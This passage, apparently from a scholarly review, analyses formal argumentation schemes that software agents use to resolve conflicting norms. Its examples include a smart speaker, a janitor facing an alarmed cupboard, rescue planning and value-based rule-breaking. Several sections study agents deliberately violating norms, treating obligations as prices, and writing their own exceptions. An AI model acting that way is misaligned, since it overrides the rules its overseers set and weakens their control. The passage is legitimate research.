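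The paper's running example is a smart speaker that overhears signs of a serious danger to society. Legal norms require the speaker to comply with the law, the user's norms require it to protect privacy and report the danger, and the manufacturer's norms require it to collect data without permission. By the paper's definitions, the arguments for privacy and legal compliance attack each other, and so do the arguments for privacy and data collection. The argument for data collection also attacks the one for compliance, and the argument for privacy attacks the one for reporting.

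When a Jiminy combines these arguments, it finds two preferred extensions. In one, the speaker protects privacy. In the other, it collects data without permission and reports the danger. Pooling the norms adds an argument that combines the manufacturer's norm that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there with the law's norm that a company doing business there must comply with Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This argument conflicts with collecting data without permission. Adding it leaves the dilemma unresolved and makes a third extension possible, in which the speaker obeys the law, complies with the GDPR and reports the danger.

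If lives are at risk and the law takes precedence, only the third extension remains. The argument for complying with the law defeats those for privacy and for collecting data. Privacy was the only obstacle to reporting the danger, so the user's own norm about reporting is reinstated, this time by another stakeholder's argument.

To avoid the paradoxes of deontic detachment, Jiminy does not derive one obligation from another. An obligation can therefore rest on only one norm of duty, so there is no chain of duties to rank by its weakest or last link. But Jiminy then has the same problem as Greedy. In the order puzzle, the corporal would be obliged to turn the heating on and keep the window shut, and the Colonel's order would not apply until the heating was on.

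Making precedence depend on the circumstances also shifts some of the disagreement to what those circumstances are. Stakeholders can dispute whether lives are at risk, and Liao and colleagues allow for further argument about that. They present Jiminy's own norms as a check on biases that stakeholders introduce through theirs. But somebody has to write Jiminy's norms too, and in the hardest cases that person decides which stakeholder prevails. If Jiminy's norms don't cover a case or contradict each other, several extensions remain, and the agent has to choose among them without a ranking.

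## The schemes working together in one example

The 2008 paper tries out its schemes on an agent that works as a janitor. He ought to clean a dirty floor and needs a mop, which is in a cupboard marked for authorised personnel only. As the janitor he is authorised. But opening the cupboard sets off an alarm, which he is forbidden to do. Cleaning is part of his job, so he ranks it above keeping the alarm quiet. His knowledge base contains seven predicates:

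- `dirtyFloor`
- `implies(dirtyFloor, obliged(cleanFloor))`
- `implies(openCupboard, setOffAlarm)`
- `obliged(not(openCupboard))`
- `obliged(not(setOffAlarm))`
- `permission(openCupboard)`
- `higherPriority(obliged(cleanFloor), obliged(not(setOffAlarm)))`

According to the paper, he should clearly open the cupboard, even though the alarm will go off.

### From the dirty floor to the alarm

Nothing in the knowledge base connects cleaning with the cupboard. The paper assumes that the agent also has a planner, a program that works out the actions needed to achieve a goal, and describes this as a simplification. In the paper's drawing of the graph, the planner takes the place of a scheme with `cleanFloor` as its premise and `openCupboard` as its conclusion.

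The table lists the steps in the order the algorithm finds them. The permission and the priority both undercut uses of the honouring scheme, as intended in the paper.

| Round | Scheme | Premises | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modus ponens | `dirtyFloor` and the norm about dirty floors | Supports `obliged(cleanFloor)` |
| 1 | Honouring | `obliged(not(openCupboard))` | Supports `not(openCupboard)` |
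| 1 | Honouring | `obliged(not(setOffAlarm))` | Supports `not(setOffAlarm)` |
| 1 | Permission | `permission(openCupboard)` | Undercuts the step to `not(openCupboard)` |
| 2 | Honouring | `obliged(cleanFloor)` | Supports `cleanFloor` |
| 2 | Priority | `obliged(cleanFloor)` and the ranking | Undercuts the step to `not(setOffAlarm)` |
| 3 | Planner | `cleanFloor` | Supports `openCupboard` |
| 4 | Modus ponens | `openCupboard` and the rule about the alarm | Supports `setOffAlarm` |

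The negation schemes add mutual attacks between `openCupboard` and `not(openCupboard)`, and between `setOffAlarm` and `not(setOffAlarm)`.

Nothing attacks the two undercuts, so `not(openCupboard)` and `not(setOffAlarm)` lose their support, and their attacks on the janitor's plan fail. The only preferred extension contains the seven original predicates together with `obliged(cleanFloor)`, `cleanFloor`, `openCupboard` and `setOffAlarm`. The paper reports this result. This extension is also the grounded extension, so a cautious janitor reaches the same conclusions as a credulous one.

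If we instead take the permission and priority schemes exactly as printed, neither undercut applies to its intended target, and there are three extensions. In one, he opens the cupboard and the alarm goes off. In another, he leaves the cupboard shut and the alarm stays quiet. In the third, he opens the cupboard and the alarm stays quiet anyway. All three contain `cleanFloor`, including the one in which he never gets the mop.

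### Violations, and a floor that is both dirty and clean

The published extension contains no violations. Setting off the alarm should count as one, because the priority scheme leaves the prohibition in place, but the double-negation gap stops the janitor from noticing. If we add the violation scheme for prohibitions, he records a violation for the alarm and another for the cupboard. The second is wrong because he is authorised to open the cupboard. We can remove it by letting the permission block the violation scheme as well as the honouring scheme. The variations below assume this repair. The violation for the alarm is only a prediction until he opens the door.

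The extension also contains both `dirtyFloor` and `cleanFloor`, which is possible only because no scheme relates the two. A designer might add the obvious scheme that infers `not(cleanFloor)` from `dirtyFloor`. If beliefs take priority over obligations, a dirty floor would then make the janitor lose the goal of cleaning it, just as the robot at the cold store lost the goal of shutting an open door.

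The dated predicates proposed earlier solve this, since `metBy(cleanFloor, evening)` is compatible with a floor that is dirty now. The planner, as drawn, also does not distinguish goals still to be achieved from goals already achieved, so once the floor is clean, it would use the fact `cleanFloor` to send the janitor back to the cupboard. A default that the floor is not yet clean would prevent this. The variations keep the paper's shorter predicates, which we can read as predictions about the rest of the janitor's shift.

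In this example, a duty prompts the agent to start planning. By contrast, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) uses norms only to check that a plan, chosen on other grounds, is permissible before the agent carries it out. A janitor built this way would never mistake a duty for a fact, but it would also never start mopping because of a duty, since an obligation makes an act permissible without creating an intention to do it.

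He could not weigh the importance of a clean floor against setting off the alarm either. Opening the cupboard entails setting off the alarm, so the permission to open it conflicts with the prohibition on the alarm, and in Olson and colleagues' calculus the later statement prevails. He may open the cupboard if his employer permitted it after forbidding him to set off the alarm, but not if the permission came first.

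### Without the priority

If we remove the ranking, nothing blocks the step to `not(setOffAlarm)`, so it and `setOffAlarm` attack each other. There are then two preferred extensions, as the 2008 paper says. The paper also says that the agent would have to decide which norm to violate, but the extensions do not represent that choice. Both contain `cleanFloor` and `openCupboard`. In one the alarm goes off, and in the other the agent opens the alarmed door without setting it off. Neither includes the real alternative, which is to leave the floor dirty.

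An agent that chose the extension with the fewest violations would choose the one in which the alarm stays silent, then open the door and set the alarm off. Oren and Norman suggest a more cautious approach, using the grounded extension to find out which clauses of a contract definitely hold. That does not help here, because the grounded extension has the janitor opening the cupboard but contains no conclusion about the alarm.

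*Rationality Postulates* (Caminada, 2017) sets out conditions that rule out such results. A strict rule is one without exceptions, such as the rule that opening this cupboard sets off the alarm. Accepted conclusions should be *closed*, meaning that they include everything that follows from them by strict rules. They should also be *indirectly consistent*, meaning that adding everything that follows by strict rules produces no contradiction. The extension with the silent alarm fails both conditions because it lacks `setOffAlarm`, and adding it would contradict `not(setOffAlarm)`.

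Caminada gives the example of John, who is presumably married because he wears a ring, but presumably a bachelor because he goes to nightclubs. Under strict rules, a married man has a spouse and a bachelor does not. One of the remedies Caminada reviews adds the contrapositive of each strict rule, so that a man without a spouse is not married, and allows attacks only on conclusions drawn by defeasible rules. One can then conclude either that John is married and has a spouse or that he is a bachelor and has none.

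For the janitor, the reversed rules are that if the alarm stays quiet, he has not opened the cupboard, and that if he has not opened the cupboard, he has not cleaned the floor. The second rule holds only while there is no other mop. Attacks should target the honouring steps, because strict and defeasible schemes can both support the same predicate at once in this format.

He needs both the reversed rules and the restriction on attacks. The reversed rules alone give four extensions, two of them impossible. With the restriction alone, `setOffAlarm` cannot be attacked because it follows by a strict rule, while `not(setOffAlarm)` rests on an honouring step and is defeated. He would then set off the alarm as though cleaning ranked higher, although nobody has ranked it. With both, he has two extensions, which match the choice that the 2008 paper describes. In one he cleans the floor and the alarm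 goes off, and in the other the cupboard stays shut and the floor stays dirty.

Oren's 2013 model avoids the problem in another way. Its basic argument scheme recommends a whole sequence of actions, which corresponds to a path through the model of possible states. If opening the door always sets off the alarm, no path includes opening the door without setting off the alarm, so no argument can recommend doing so.

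### Without the permission

Now suppose we restore the ranking and remove `permission(openCupboard)`. The prohibition on opening the cupboard yields `not(openCupboard)`, which conflicts with the planner's conclusion. The ranking cannot resolve this conflict because it places cleaning above the alarm but doesn't cover the cupboard.

The original schemes again give two extensions. In one, the janitor opens the cupboard, cleans the floor and sets off the alarm. In the other, he leaves the cupboard shut but still cleans the floor. This second extension also includes the planner's step, because the step's premise `cleanFloor` is accepted, but the step's conclusion is defeated. The janitor therefore keeps the goal while rejecting the only means of achieving it. With Caminada's remedy, he must choose between breaking both prohibitions and leaving the floor dirty.

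A designer could replace the permission with a second ranking that puts cleaning above keeping the cupboard shut. The janitor would reach the same four new conclusions as in the original example, but he would also predict a violation of the rule about the cupboard, because a ranking, unlike a permission, does not excuse the breach. If his employer punishes violations, an authorised janitor should insist on the permission.

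### A second mop

Suppose there is a spare mop in an unlocked room downstairs. The designer restores the permission and gives the planner a second scheme, with `cleanFloor` as its premise and `fetchSpareMop` as its conclusion. Both planner schemes now apply, so the single extension contains `fetchSpareMop`, `openCupboard` and `setOffAlarm`. The janitor collects two mops and sets off the alarm unnecessarily. A scheme supports all its conclusions whenever its premises hold, and the format cannot express that either of two means is enough.

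The designer can make the two means exclude each other, which produces one extension for each mop. But the ranking still stops the janitor from obeying the prohibition on the alarm, although he could now both obey it and clean the floor. If the missing conflict condition were added, the ranking would have no effect here, because the two norms no longer conflict.

To know that the two norms don't conflict, the janitor has to consider every way of cleaning the floor. If his planner returns the first plan it finds, that plan may use the cupboard, and he would then find a conflict that using the spare mop avoids. So he can't plan for one goal at a time and check the norms afterwards. The planner has to return all the plans or look for one that satisfies both norms. The agent in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* generates both plans that comply with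 norms and plans that violate them, and compares them after generating them all. It also replans from its current state if interrupted, so a janitor who found the spare mop missing could reconsider the cupboard.

In *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues generate the plans first and then build arguments about them. Each plan has its own argumentation framework, with one argument for the plan, one for each goal that some plan can achieve, and one for each norm the plan brings into force. The argument for a goal attacks the argument for the plan if the plan fails to achieve that goal, and the argument for a norm attacks it if the plan violates that norm. Arguments for goals and norms attack each other only when those goals or norms conflict, and the agent's preferences determine which of those attacks succeed. A plan is justified if its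 argument is in at least one preferred extension.

In this form, the janitor's goal is a clean floor. Norms apply to actions, so the prohibition on setting off the alarm becomes a ban on opening the alarmed cupboard. With only one mop, the goal conflicts with the ban and defeats it, because cleaning ranks higher. The ban can no longer defeat the plan to open the cupboard, so that plan is justified despite the violation. The goal and the ban conflict only if no other action could achieve the goal, so they do not conflict when there are two mops. Nothing defeats the ban in that case, so it defeats the plan to open the cupboard, and only the plan to use the spare mop is justified. The result is right in both cases.

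This result takes some care to obtain. Under the definition, a goal and a ban conflict only if the forbidden action directly brings about something that the goal requires. Opening a cupboard provides a mop but doesn't clean a floor, so the designer has to list having a mop among the goal's requirements. Otherwise the ban would defeat the plan even when there is no other mop. The condition that no other action could do the job appears in the text of the definition but not in its formula. By the formula alone, both plans are justified. The plan that uses the spare mop is still preferred, because when plans do equally well on goals, Shams and colleagues prefer the one that does better on norms, which, without a ranking, is the one with fewer violations.

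The closure and consistency conditions are easy to satisfy here because the planner works out the effects of actions before any arguments exist, and the arguments use no strict rules. The designer can therefore include the fact that the door sets off the alarm in the action's description and use the arguments for goals and norms.

Timing can remove a conflict, just as a second mop can. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, give each goal a period during which it must hold and define conflicts relative to a particular plan. If the ban on opening the door ends at eight and the floor has to be clean from noon to one, the janitor can obey the ban and still use the mop in the cupboard. They also distinguish direct conflicts, where one norm demands what another forbids, from indirect conflicts, which arise through the effects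 of actions. The janitor's conflict is indirect, so comparing the wording of a rule about floors with that of a rule about alarms would not reveal it.

### A duty to report the alarm

Finally, suppose the cupboard contains only the mop and anyone who sets off the alarm must tell security. The designer adds `implies(setOffAlarm, obliged(reported))`. The janitor predicts `setOffAlarm`, so he acquires the duty at once, and the honouring scheme adds `reported`. If the planner then looks for a way to report, the janitor may phone security about an alarm that has not gone off, just as the office agent might have paid for paper that nobody had ordered.

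It helps him to know in advance that opening the cupboard will mean a phone call, since he may prefer to wait for a colleague with a key to the alarm. But the duty should become a task only when the alarm has gone off. The designer can ensure this by adding `setOffAlarm` only to the forecast and using a separate predicate for an alarm that has actually sounded.

She could instead make the duty depend on the violation, as with the open door at the cold store. The duty would then never arise under the published schemes, because they never record the violation. With the repairs, it would arise once the violation actually occurs, but an alarm that the janitor has permission to set off would go unreported, even if security needed the report to decide whether to send a guard.

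## Deciding whether to violate a norm

In the 2008 paper, the agent decides which norms to violate when the schemes leave several preferred extensions and nobody has ranked the norms. The agent supposes that it will not honour one of its obligations, recalculates the extensions, and repeats this until only one remains. It can try this with different obligations and compare the results. If it attaches gains and losses to predicates, it can choose which norms to ignore to maximise its utility.

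### Supposing a violation

Take the janitor again, without his ranking of cleaning above the alarm. The schemes gave him two extensions, and he opened the alarmed cupboard in both, so neither contained the option of leaving the floor dirty. Suppositions do better. (They have to take the form `ignored(obliged(G))`, because no scheme uses the predicate that the paper prescribes.)

He has two real options. If he supposes that he will ignore the prohibition on setting off the alarm, there is one extension, in which he opens the cupboard, cleans the floor and sets off the alarm. If he supposes instead that he will ignore the duty to clean, `cleanFloor` loses its support, and so do `openCupboard` and `setOffAlarm`. There is again one extension, in which he does not set off the alarm.

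To choose between them, he needs to assign values to the outcomes. Suppose a clean floor is worth 5 to him and the alarm is worth −3. Opening the cupboard then totals 2 and leaving the floor dirty totals 0, so he should clean. If the alarm is worth −8 because it wakes a ward full of patients, he should leave the floor dirty. The schemes show which violations he can coherently plan, but they don't provide these values or show which violation is right.

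A janitor who chose the option with the fewest recorded violations, instead of comparing utilities, would always leave the floor dirty. The extension with the alarm contains a predicted violation, but the one with the dirty floor contains none, because the violation scheme requires `not(cleanFloor)` and ignoring a duty removes `cleanFloor` without adding its negation. To correct this, the agent should also count every duty to act that it ignores and that nothing else in the extension fulfils.

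The procedure also doesn't limit how many norms the agent may ignore. If the janitor ignores both the duty to clean and the prohibition on the alarm, he gets a single extension too, which satisfies the paper's stopping condition.

### Dropping as few norms as possible

Oren, Luck, Miles and Norman proposed a companion heuristic that does set a limit. It represents norms as points in a graph and draws a line between any two that conflict. The agent then drops as few norms as it can while leaving no conflicts among the rest.

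We can read each line as a pair of arguments attacking each other. The preferred extensions are then the sets of compatible norms to which no other norm can be added without creating a conflict, and the heuristic picks one of the largest. The robot that had to deliver a sample to a ward, collect linen there and wait at the front desk has two preferred extensions. Waiting conflicts with both of the other duties, which are compatible with each other, so one extension contains only the duty to wait and the other contains the two duties on the ward. The heuristic picks the second because it is larger, so the robot drops the duty to wait.

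That is sensible if the duties matter about equally. But if the visitor at the desk is bringing a donor heart, the robot should wait, however many norms it drops by doing so. A graph that joins only pairs of norms also misses conflicts that arise only among three or more. If a robot has three errands but only enough charge for any two, no two errands conflict, so the graph has no lines and the robot tries to do all three.

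Joyce's dissertation, written in 2020 and posted online in 2025, applies graph colouring to the problem. It gives conflicting norms different colours, so an agent could follow all the norms of one colour together. But using few colours may not let the agent keep as many norms as possible. Suppose two norms conflict with each other, and each also conflicts with two others of its own. An agent that drops the first two can follow the remaining four. With two colours, each colour covers only three of the six norms. Colours seem more useful when duties can wait, since the agent can then follow each colour in turn and drop nothing.

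### Comparing whole courses of action

An agent that uses utilities or graphs can explain little about why it chose one violation over another. Oren wanted the decision to consist of arguments so that a non-expert could follow it. His 2013 model has four main schemes, and the first three have critical questions. In this model, a "course" is a sequence of joint actions by all the agents.

- *AS1*: in this situation, the agents should follow this course. Is there another course they could follow? Is there one they prefer?
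- *AS2*: this course is preferable to another because it achieves a goal that the other does not. Does some other course achieve a more important goal? Does this one violate a norm?
- *AS3*: this course is less preferable than another because, permissions aside, it violates a norm that the other respects. Does the goal it achieves matter more than the violation? Does the violation prevent a worse one? Is there a permission that excuses it?
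- *AS4*: there is a permission that excuses the violation.

AS1 gives every possible course an argument in its favour. These arguments all attack one another, since only one course can happen. The other schemes resolve this conflict. An argument that course A is preferable to course B attacks B's attack on A, rather than B itself, so A still defeats B but B no longer defeats A. Five further schemes state preferences, for example that an agent would rather achieve a certain goal than avoid a certain violation, or would rather violate one norm than another.

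In Oren's example, an employee can go to work or visit her ill mother in hospital, and her boss can fire her or keep her on. She wants to see her mother and keep her job, and the boss wants the work done. The boss is obliged not to fire her but is permitted to if she misses work. If these goals are not ranked, several courses of action are not ruled out, including both in which she keeps her job.

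Oren reports that ranking the visit above the job leaves only the course in which she visits her mother and keeps her job. That ranking should not be enough, because she also keeps her job if she goes to work and the boss does nothing. The two courses differ in whether she sees her mother or the work gets done, so choosing the first also requires ranking the visit above the work.

The employee can miss work and keep her job even though the boss may fire her, because the permission only removes an objection to firing her and gives the boss no reason to do it. Oren then gives the boss the goal of keeping her if the work gets done and firing her if it doesn't. With this goal, she loses her job if she visits the hospital.

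The model does not automatically prefer fewer violations to more, because other factors, such as how long a violation lasts, could also matter. But until someone states a further preference, the schemes treat a robot that exceeds its speed limit for one second the same as one that exceeds it all shift. The method also requires all the agents to agree on a course of action, and the number of arguments can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

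### Choosing among plans

Shams and colleagues give a definite rule for choosing. It starts from their test of whether a plan is justified, that is, whether some preferred extension contains the argument for it. Their 2016 paper compares two plans in three steps:

1. A justified plan is better than an unjustified one.
2. If both are justified, the plan that does better on goals is better.
3. If they do equally well on goals, the plan that does better on norms is better.

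The agent uses its ranking to compare the goals that plans achieve. Plan A does at least as well as plan B if, for every goal that only B achieves, only A achieves a more important one. For norms, A does at least as well if, for every norm that only A violates, only B violates a more important one. If the ranking cannot compare all the plans, the agent counts goals achieved and norms violated, preferring more goals and fewer violations.

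The paper's example is an employee with three goals: to go on strike, to submit a report and to gain a certificate. She cannot do the first two together, because the report requires her to be in the office. Four norms can come into force, depending on what she does:

- If she takes company funding, she must attend a meeting.
- If she takes the theory test for the certificate, she must attend an interview.
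- While on maternity leave, she must not go to the office.
- While on maternity leave, she must not attend meetings.

She ranks the interview above the meeting, and the report above staying away from the office. There are four plans:

| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms violated | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report | None | No |
| 2 | Report, certificate | Meeting | Yes |
| 3 | Report, certificate | Meeting, staying away from the office | Yes |
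| 4 | Strike, certificate | Meeting | Yes |

Plan 1 violates no norms, but it does not get her the certificate, even though nothing in the plan conflicts with getting it. The argument for that goal therefore defeats the plan. The other three plans achieve two goals each. Since she has not ranked the strike against the report, she counts violations, and plans 2 and 4 tie for best with one each.

So the employee rejects a plan that complies with every norm and chooses one that violates a norm. She excuses missing the meeting on the grounds that the interview matters more, but she has to attend an interview only because she chose to take the test. An agent using this rule can take on a higher duty to escape a lower one, much as an agent could escape a commitment by making the opposite one if conflicting promises cancelled out. A designer could prevent this by accepting a duty as an excuse only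 if the agent did not bring it on itself, or had no other way to reach a goal that ranks above the violated norm.

The switch from ranking to counting can also reverse a choice when plans that nobody would choose are added. Suppose a hospital robot ranks delivering a medicine above both collecting the linen and delivering the post, but has not ranked the linen against the post. It has two justified plans, one that delivers the medicine and one that does the other two errands. Under the ranking, it chooses the medicine. Now add a plan that only collects the linen and a plan that only delivers the post. The ranking cannot compare these two plans with each other, so the rule switches to counting for *all* the plans, and the robot does the two errands instead of delivering the medicine. Counting only where the ranking gives no answer would avoid this reversal, but the robot's preferences could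 then be circular. It is safer to give the robot a complete ranking.

An incomplete ranking also weakens norms. When a goal conflicts with a norm and neither ranks above the other, each defeats the other, so some extension contains the goal but not the norm. A plan needs only one extension, so the norm never stops the agent from pursuing the goal. Designers who want a norm to constrain a goal must explicitly rank the norm above it.

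#### An earthquake and a water supply

The later version by Shams and colleagues, in which goals have set periods, keeps these three steps but allows a designer to swap the last two, so that norms come before goals. Its example is a program that advises a rescue team after an earthquake. The team wants to run a hospital from time 5 to time 8, which takes medics, medicine and water. It also wants a secure camp with a shelter at time 15. There are three norms:

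- It must not build the shelter within three time units of detecting aftershocks.
- It must stop distributing water within two units of detecting contamination.
- It must not stop distributing water within three units of building the shelter.

Every plan below respects the norm about aftershocks.

| Plan | Hospital | Camp | Norms violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Not stopping the water after building |
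| 2 | Yes | Yes | Both norms about water |
| 3 | No | Yes | None |
| 4 | No | Yes | Both norms about water |

Shams and colleagues find that, without a ranking, plan 4 is not justified because it keeps distributing contaminated water after time 8, when there is no hospital to supply. Plans 1 and 2 achieve one more goal than plan 3, and plan 1 has fewer violations than plan 2, so plan 1 is best. If the team ranks the norm on stopping the water as more important than the hospital, plans 1 and 2 are no longer justified, and plan 3, which violates no norms, becomes the best.

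The example's structure is clear, but it misidentifies one of the conflicts. It treats the norm against stopping the water as a threat to the hospital, although the hospital needs water and following this norm keeps it flowing. The actual conflict in plan 1 is between the two norms about water. The team finishes the shelter at time 14 and detects contamination at time 15, so one norm requires it to stop the water and the other forbids it. With this correction, plan 1 is still justified, because the contamination norm excuses the violation. Plan 2 is no longer justified, because it ignores the contamination norm when that norm applies and then stops the water at time 15 for no reason. To reject plan 1, the team would have to rank keeping the water on above stopping contaminated water, which it is unlikely to want.

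Plan 2 without the water test and the shut-off would rank above all four plans under the rule for comparing them, even though everyone would drink the contaminated water. It achieves both goals and violates no norm, because detecting contamination is an optional action in the model and the duty to stop the water arises only after the team has taken it. Any method that scores violations has this weakness when an agent can avoid triggering a norm by not checking for the problem. The designer can address this by treating contamination as an event that happens to the team, or by adding a duty to test the water.

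### Returning to the values behind a norm

The water example suggests that an agent should know what a norm is for. A team that understood why it had to stop distributing contaminated water would not think that leaving the water untested counted as compliance.

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, base their account of violation on the moral philosopher R. M. Hare's view that most people mostly apply principles they have learned, and only occasionally think a moral question through from the beginning. Norms store the results of such thinking so that people need not repeat it. When a norm fits a situation badly, the agent should therefore go back to the values the norm was meant to serve.

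Bench-Capon and Modgil's simplest case adapts an example of Hart's. A town puts up bollards to keep vehicles out of a park and protect the people in it. When someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards keep out the ambulance. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that a designer can prove that the bollards prevent every accident in her model, but the proof covers only the situations she thought to include. A rule that penalized drivers for entering would not block the ambulance, but it would give its driver a reason to stay out.

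In the value-based approach, an action can promote, demote or leave a value unaffected, which gives the agent reasons for and against the action. An argument fails only if the value behind an attacking argument ranks at least as high as its own. Two agents with different rankings can therefore accept different arguments from the same set.

Bench-Capon and Modgil work through the rule that British drivers keep to the left. It serves progress and safety by preventing collisions. Suppose a parked vehicle blocks your lane, another car is coming towards you, and both of you could stop in time. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 combinations. These are the results that matter:

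| Your action | Oncoming driver's action | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | Any | Your progress and safety |
| Stop | Any | Your progress |
| Change lane | Continues or slows down | The progress and safety of both drivers |
| Change lane | Stops | The other driver's progress |
| Change lane | Changes lane | The other driver's progress and safety |
| Change lane | Mounts the pavement | Possibly pedestrians' safety |
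| Mount the pavement | Any | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

Keeping to the left now works against at least one of the values that the rule serves, because the driver either hits the obstacle or stops and gets nowhere. Changing lane works well only if the other driver stops, so most people would wait. If the road ahead is empty, changing lane has no drawback and is better than waiting. It is also better than driving on the pavement, even late at night when there are probably no pedestrians. The driver can therefore use the values to decide both whether to violate the rule and how. Deciding how would be harder with a single ranked list of norms, since changing lane and mounting the pavement both break the rule about keeping left.

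One could object that passing a parked car is not a violation, because any sensible reading of the rule allows it. Bench-Capon and Modgil can accept this, since they expect good violations to turn into exceptions. Once someone has thought a case through, its main features can become an exception for next time. They mention that American courts developed an exception for cars to the constitutional limits on searches. In the repaired 2008 format, the driver's reasoning could produce a new scheme for inferring an exception whenever something blocks the lane and the other lane is clear. But an agent that writes exceptions into its own norms can excuse anything it does, so it would be wise to have someone else approve them. Until an exception is approved, the agent should record a violation.

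The approach also depends on how finely the values distinguish outcomes. In the table, stopping demotes your progress whether the obstacle will be gone in a minute or stay all day. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave for later work how much an action promotes or demotes a value, though they suggest calculating expected value when the outcome depends on the other driver. Without degrees of promotion and demotion, a driver who ranks safety first and counts any risk as demoting it would wait behind a lorry all day if a slow tractor were always somewhere in view.

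Some norms work because people do *not* reconsider them. Drivers can pass each other at speed because each expects the other to keep left. If every driver decided each time whether keeping left was safer, drivers would be harder to predict and the rule would protect everyone less. An agent should count this loss of predictability among the effects of a violation. In the example, the loss is small because everyone expects drivers to go round parked cars.

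Someone also has to supply the ranking of values. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving it from court decisions, which often show that a judge put one value above another, and from fables and parables, which people wrote to recommend such rankings. They are wary of extracting norms from large numbers of cases, because this yields the usual rule and misses exceptional cases. Several rankings may fit the evidence, and Bench-Capon and Modgil think some variety among agents may be welcome.

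They illustrate this with a fable in which an ant agrees to pay a grasshopper for singing all summer. If the harvest then fails, the ant can keep its word and starve, or break it and let the grasshopper starve, and they hold that either choice is justifiable. If there is plenty of food, however, no acceptable ranking lets the ant refuse to pay. Limiting the agent to acceptable rankings therefore rules out the worst choices, but the agent must still decide what to do when the harvest fails, much as it had to when there were several preferred extensions.

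### Desires, punishments and rewards

The agents considered so far mostly violate norms to satisfy other norms or goals they have been given, but an agent may also violate a norm because it wants something else. Modgil and Luck, in *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*, let such an agent argue with the agents that enforce the norms. Enforcement should not be automatic, in their view, because the enforcers may be wrong about the facts or may obstruct an agent for no good reason.

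In their example, an agent is going to a conference in Hawaii and wants to stay on Waikiki beach. A norm requires it to stay in a cheap hotel. The agents first settle the facts. One forecaster predicts cool weather and another predicts heat, and after some argument about which of them is more reliable, they agree that it will be hot. Only then do they argue about goals, which keeps the agent's wishes from influencing its beliefs. The dialogue about the hotel goes as follows:

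1. The agent argues for the beach, and an agent representing the norm argues for the cheap hotel. Each argument attacks the other.
2. The norm's representative argues that norms come before desires. The agent replies that it may put its desire first because the project has plenty of money left. The beach prevails.
3. An enforcer threatens to withhold funding for the agent's trip to a meeting in Leipzig. The agent answers that it would rather have the beach than the funding, and accepts the punishment.
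4. Another enforcer offers a laptop, which the agent wants. The agent agrees that the laptop matters more than the beach, and books the cheap hotel.

The threat of punishment attacks the agent's desire to go to the beach, but the desire does not attack the threat. If the attack fails, both arguments can be accepted together, so the agent goes to the beach and loses its funding. The reward and the desire, however, attack each other, because the agent cannot have both the beach and the laptop.

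The agent can also dispute the grounds for a punishment. The enforcer may withhold funding only if the Leipzig meeting is unrelated to a European Union project. If the agent had shown that the two were related, the enforcer would have had to drop the threat. This is an advantage over a fixed penalty, which applies even when the enforcer has misunderstood the case.

### Obligations as prices

The Hawaii dialogue invites an objection to weighing violations at all, because the agent treats the hotel rule much like a price. It is willing to lose the Leipzig funding for the beach, and it gives up the beach when it gets a better offer. A customer who pays for a beach room does nothing wrong and owes no one an explanation, but breaking a promise because something nicer came up is wrong even if the person gladly accepts the consequences. Agents that treat obligations as prices will break any norm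 for a large enough gain, and those with more resources can bear the consequences of breaking more of them.

The objection is strongest against adding up utilities. Setting off the alarm lowered the janitor's utility by 3, so any benefit worth more than 3 justified it, even if that benefit was the sum of several trivial ones. If the 3 stands for a fine, it also shrinks as the chance of detection falls, so a janitor who thinks he is half as likely to be caught gives the prohibition half as much weight, even though the alarm is just as loud.

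This objection is also strong against Modgil and Luck. They say they do not treat norms as motivating in themselves, so an agent needs some other motive to comply. When the agent's desire prevails, the agent adopts it as an intention and the enforcer adopts the punishment. Nobody records a violation, so once the agent has lost its funding as punishment, it has nothing left to answer for. The reward is also a problem, because an agent that follows the hotel rule to get a laptop has no reason to follow it next year, when it already has one.

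Bench-Capon and Modgil mention Kant's view that obeying the law has moral worth only if one does it for the law's sake, and suggest that moral worth may not matter for machines. That may be right, but an agent's reason for complying still matters because it determines when the agent will stop complying.

A defender of weighing can reply that comparing norms does not require deciding how many goals would make up for a violation. In the framework of Shams and colleagues, suppose a norm ranks above every goal and every other norm that conflicts with it. Nothing can then defeat the argument for that norm, so no plan that violates it is justified, however many other goals the plan achieves. This reply works only where the ranking is complete. As we saw, a norm that nobody has ranked against a goal gives way to that goal, which makes it easier to override than most norms that can be outweighed.

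The repaired 2008 schemes support a different reply. They do not stop the agent from choosing badly, but they keep the obligation in force when the agent decides to break it. They also record the violation, so further duties to report, apologise or repair the damage can follow. A customer who has paid has none of these duties. The agent in Hawaii would look less like a customer if its decision to stay on the beach were recorded as a violation and gave it a duty to explain itself to whoever set the hotel rule.

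Bench-Capon and Modgil hold that the agent should weigh what the norm protects rather than the penalty for breaking it. The ambulance driver should consider the safety of the people in the park, not the fine. This separates good violations from profitable ones better than either of the other replies does, but it still lets an agent trade what the norm protects for its own goals. In the road example, a driver who cares enough about his own progress will change lane in front of an oncoming car and trust it to stop, putting someone else at risk. The requirement that his ranking of values be acceptable to the society he drives in rules this out, but the argument schemes cannot check whether the ranking meets that requirement.

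An agent cannot always refuse to weigh violations. When two norms conflict and no permission applies, it will violate one of them whatever it does. Someone who has promised Jones to meet him and promised Smith not to meet Jones can ask which promise matters more without being willing to break either one for gain.

An agent may still take penalties into account, since a fine uses up money that it may need for something else. But it is a mistake to treat the fine as the violation's only drawback. A janitor who considers only the fine will set off the alarm whenever his supervisor is on holiday. If he also considers the patients the alarm would wake, he will look for the spare mop instead.

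## Justifying a violation to others

If the hospital punishes every violation alike, a janitor who set off the alarm and woke the patients for a good reason gets the same punishment as one who did it out of boredom. To treat them differently, the hospital needs to know why the janitor set off the alarm, and it usually has to get part of that information from the janitor.

### Four kinds of disobedience

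Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define disobedience as intentional norm violation and divide it into four types. They use "the institution" to mean whoever sets and enforces the norms. Their paper is conceptual, so they argue from examples and report no experiment.

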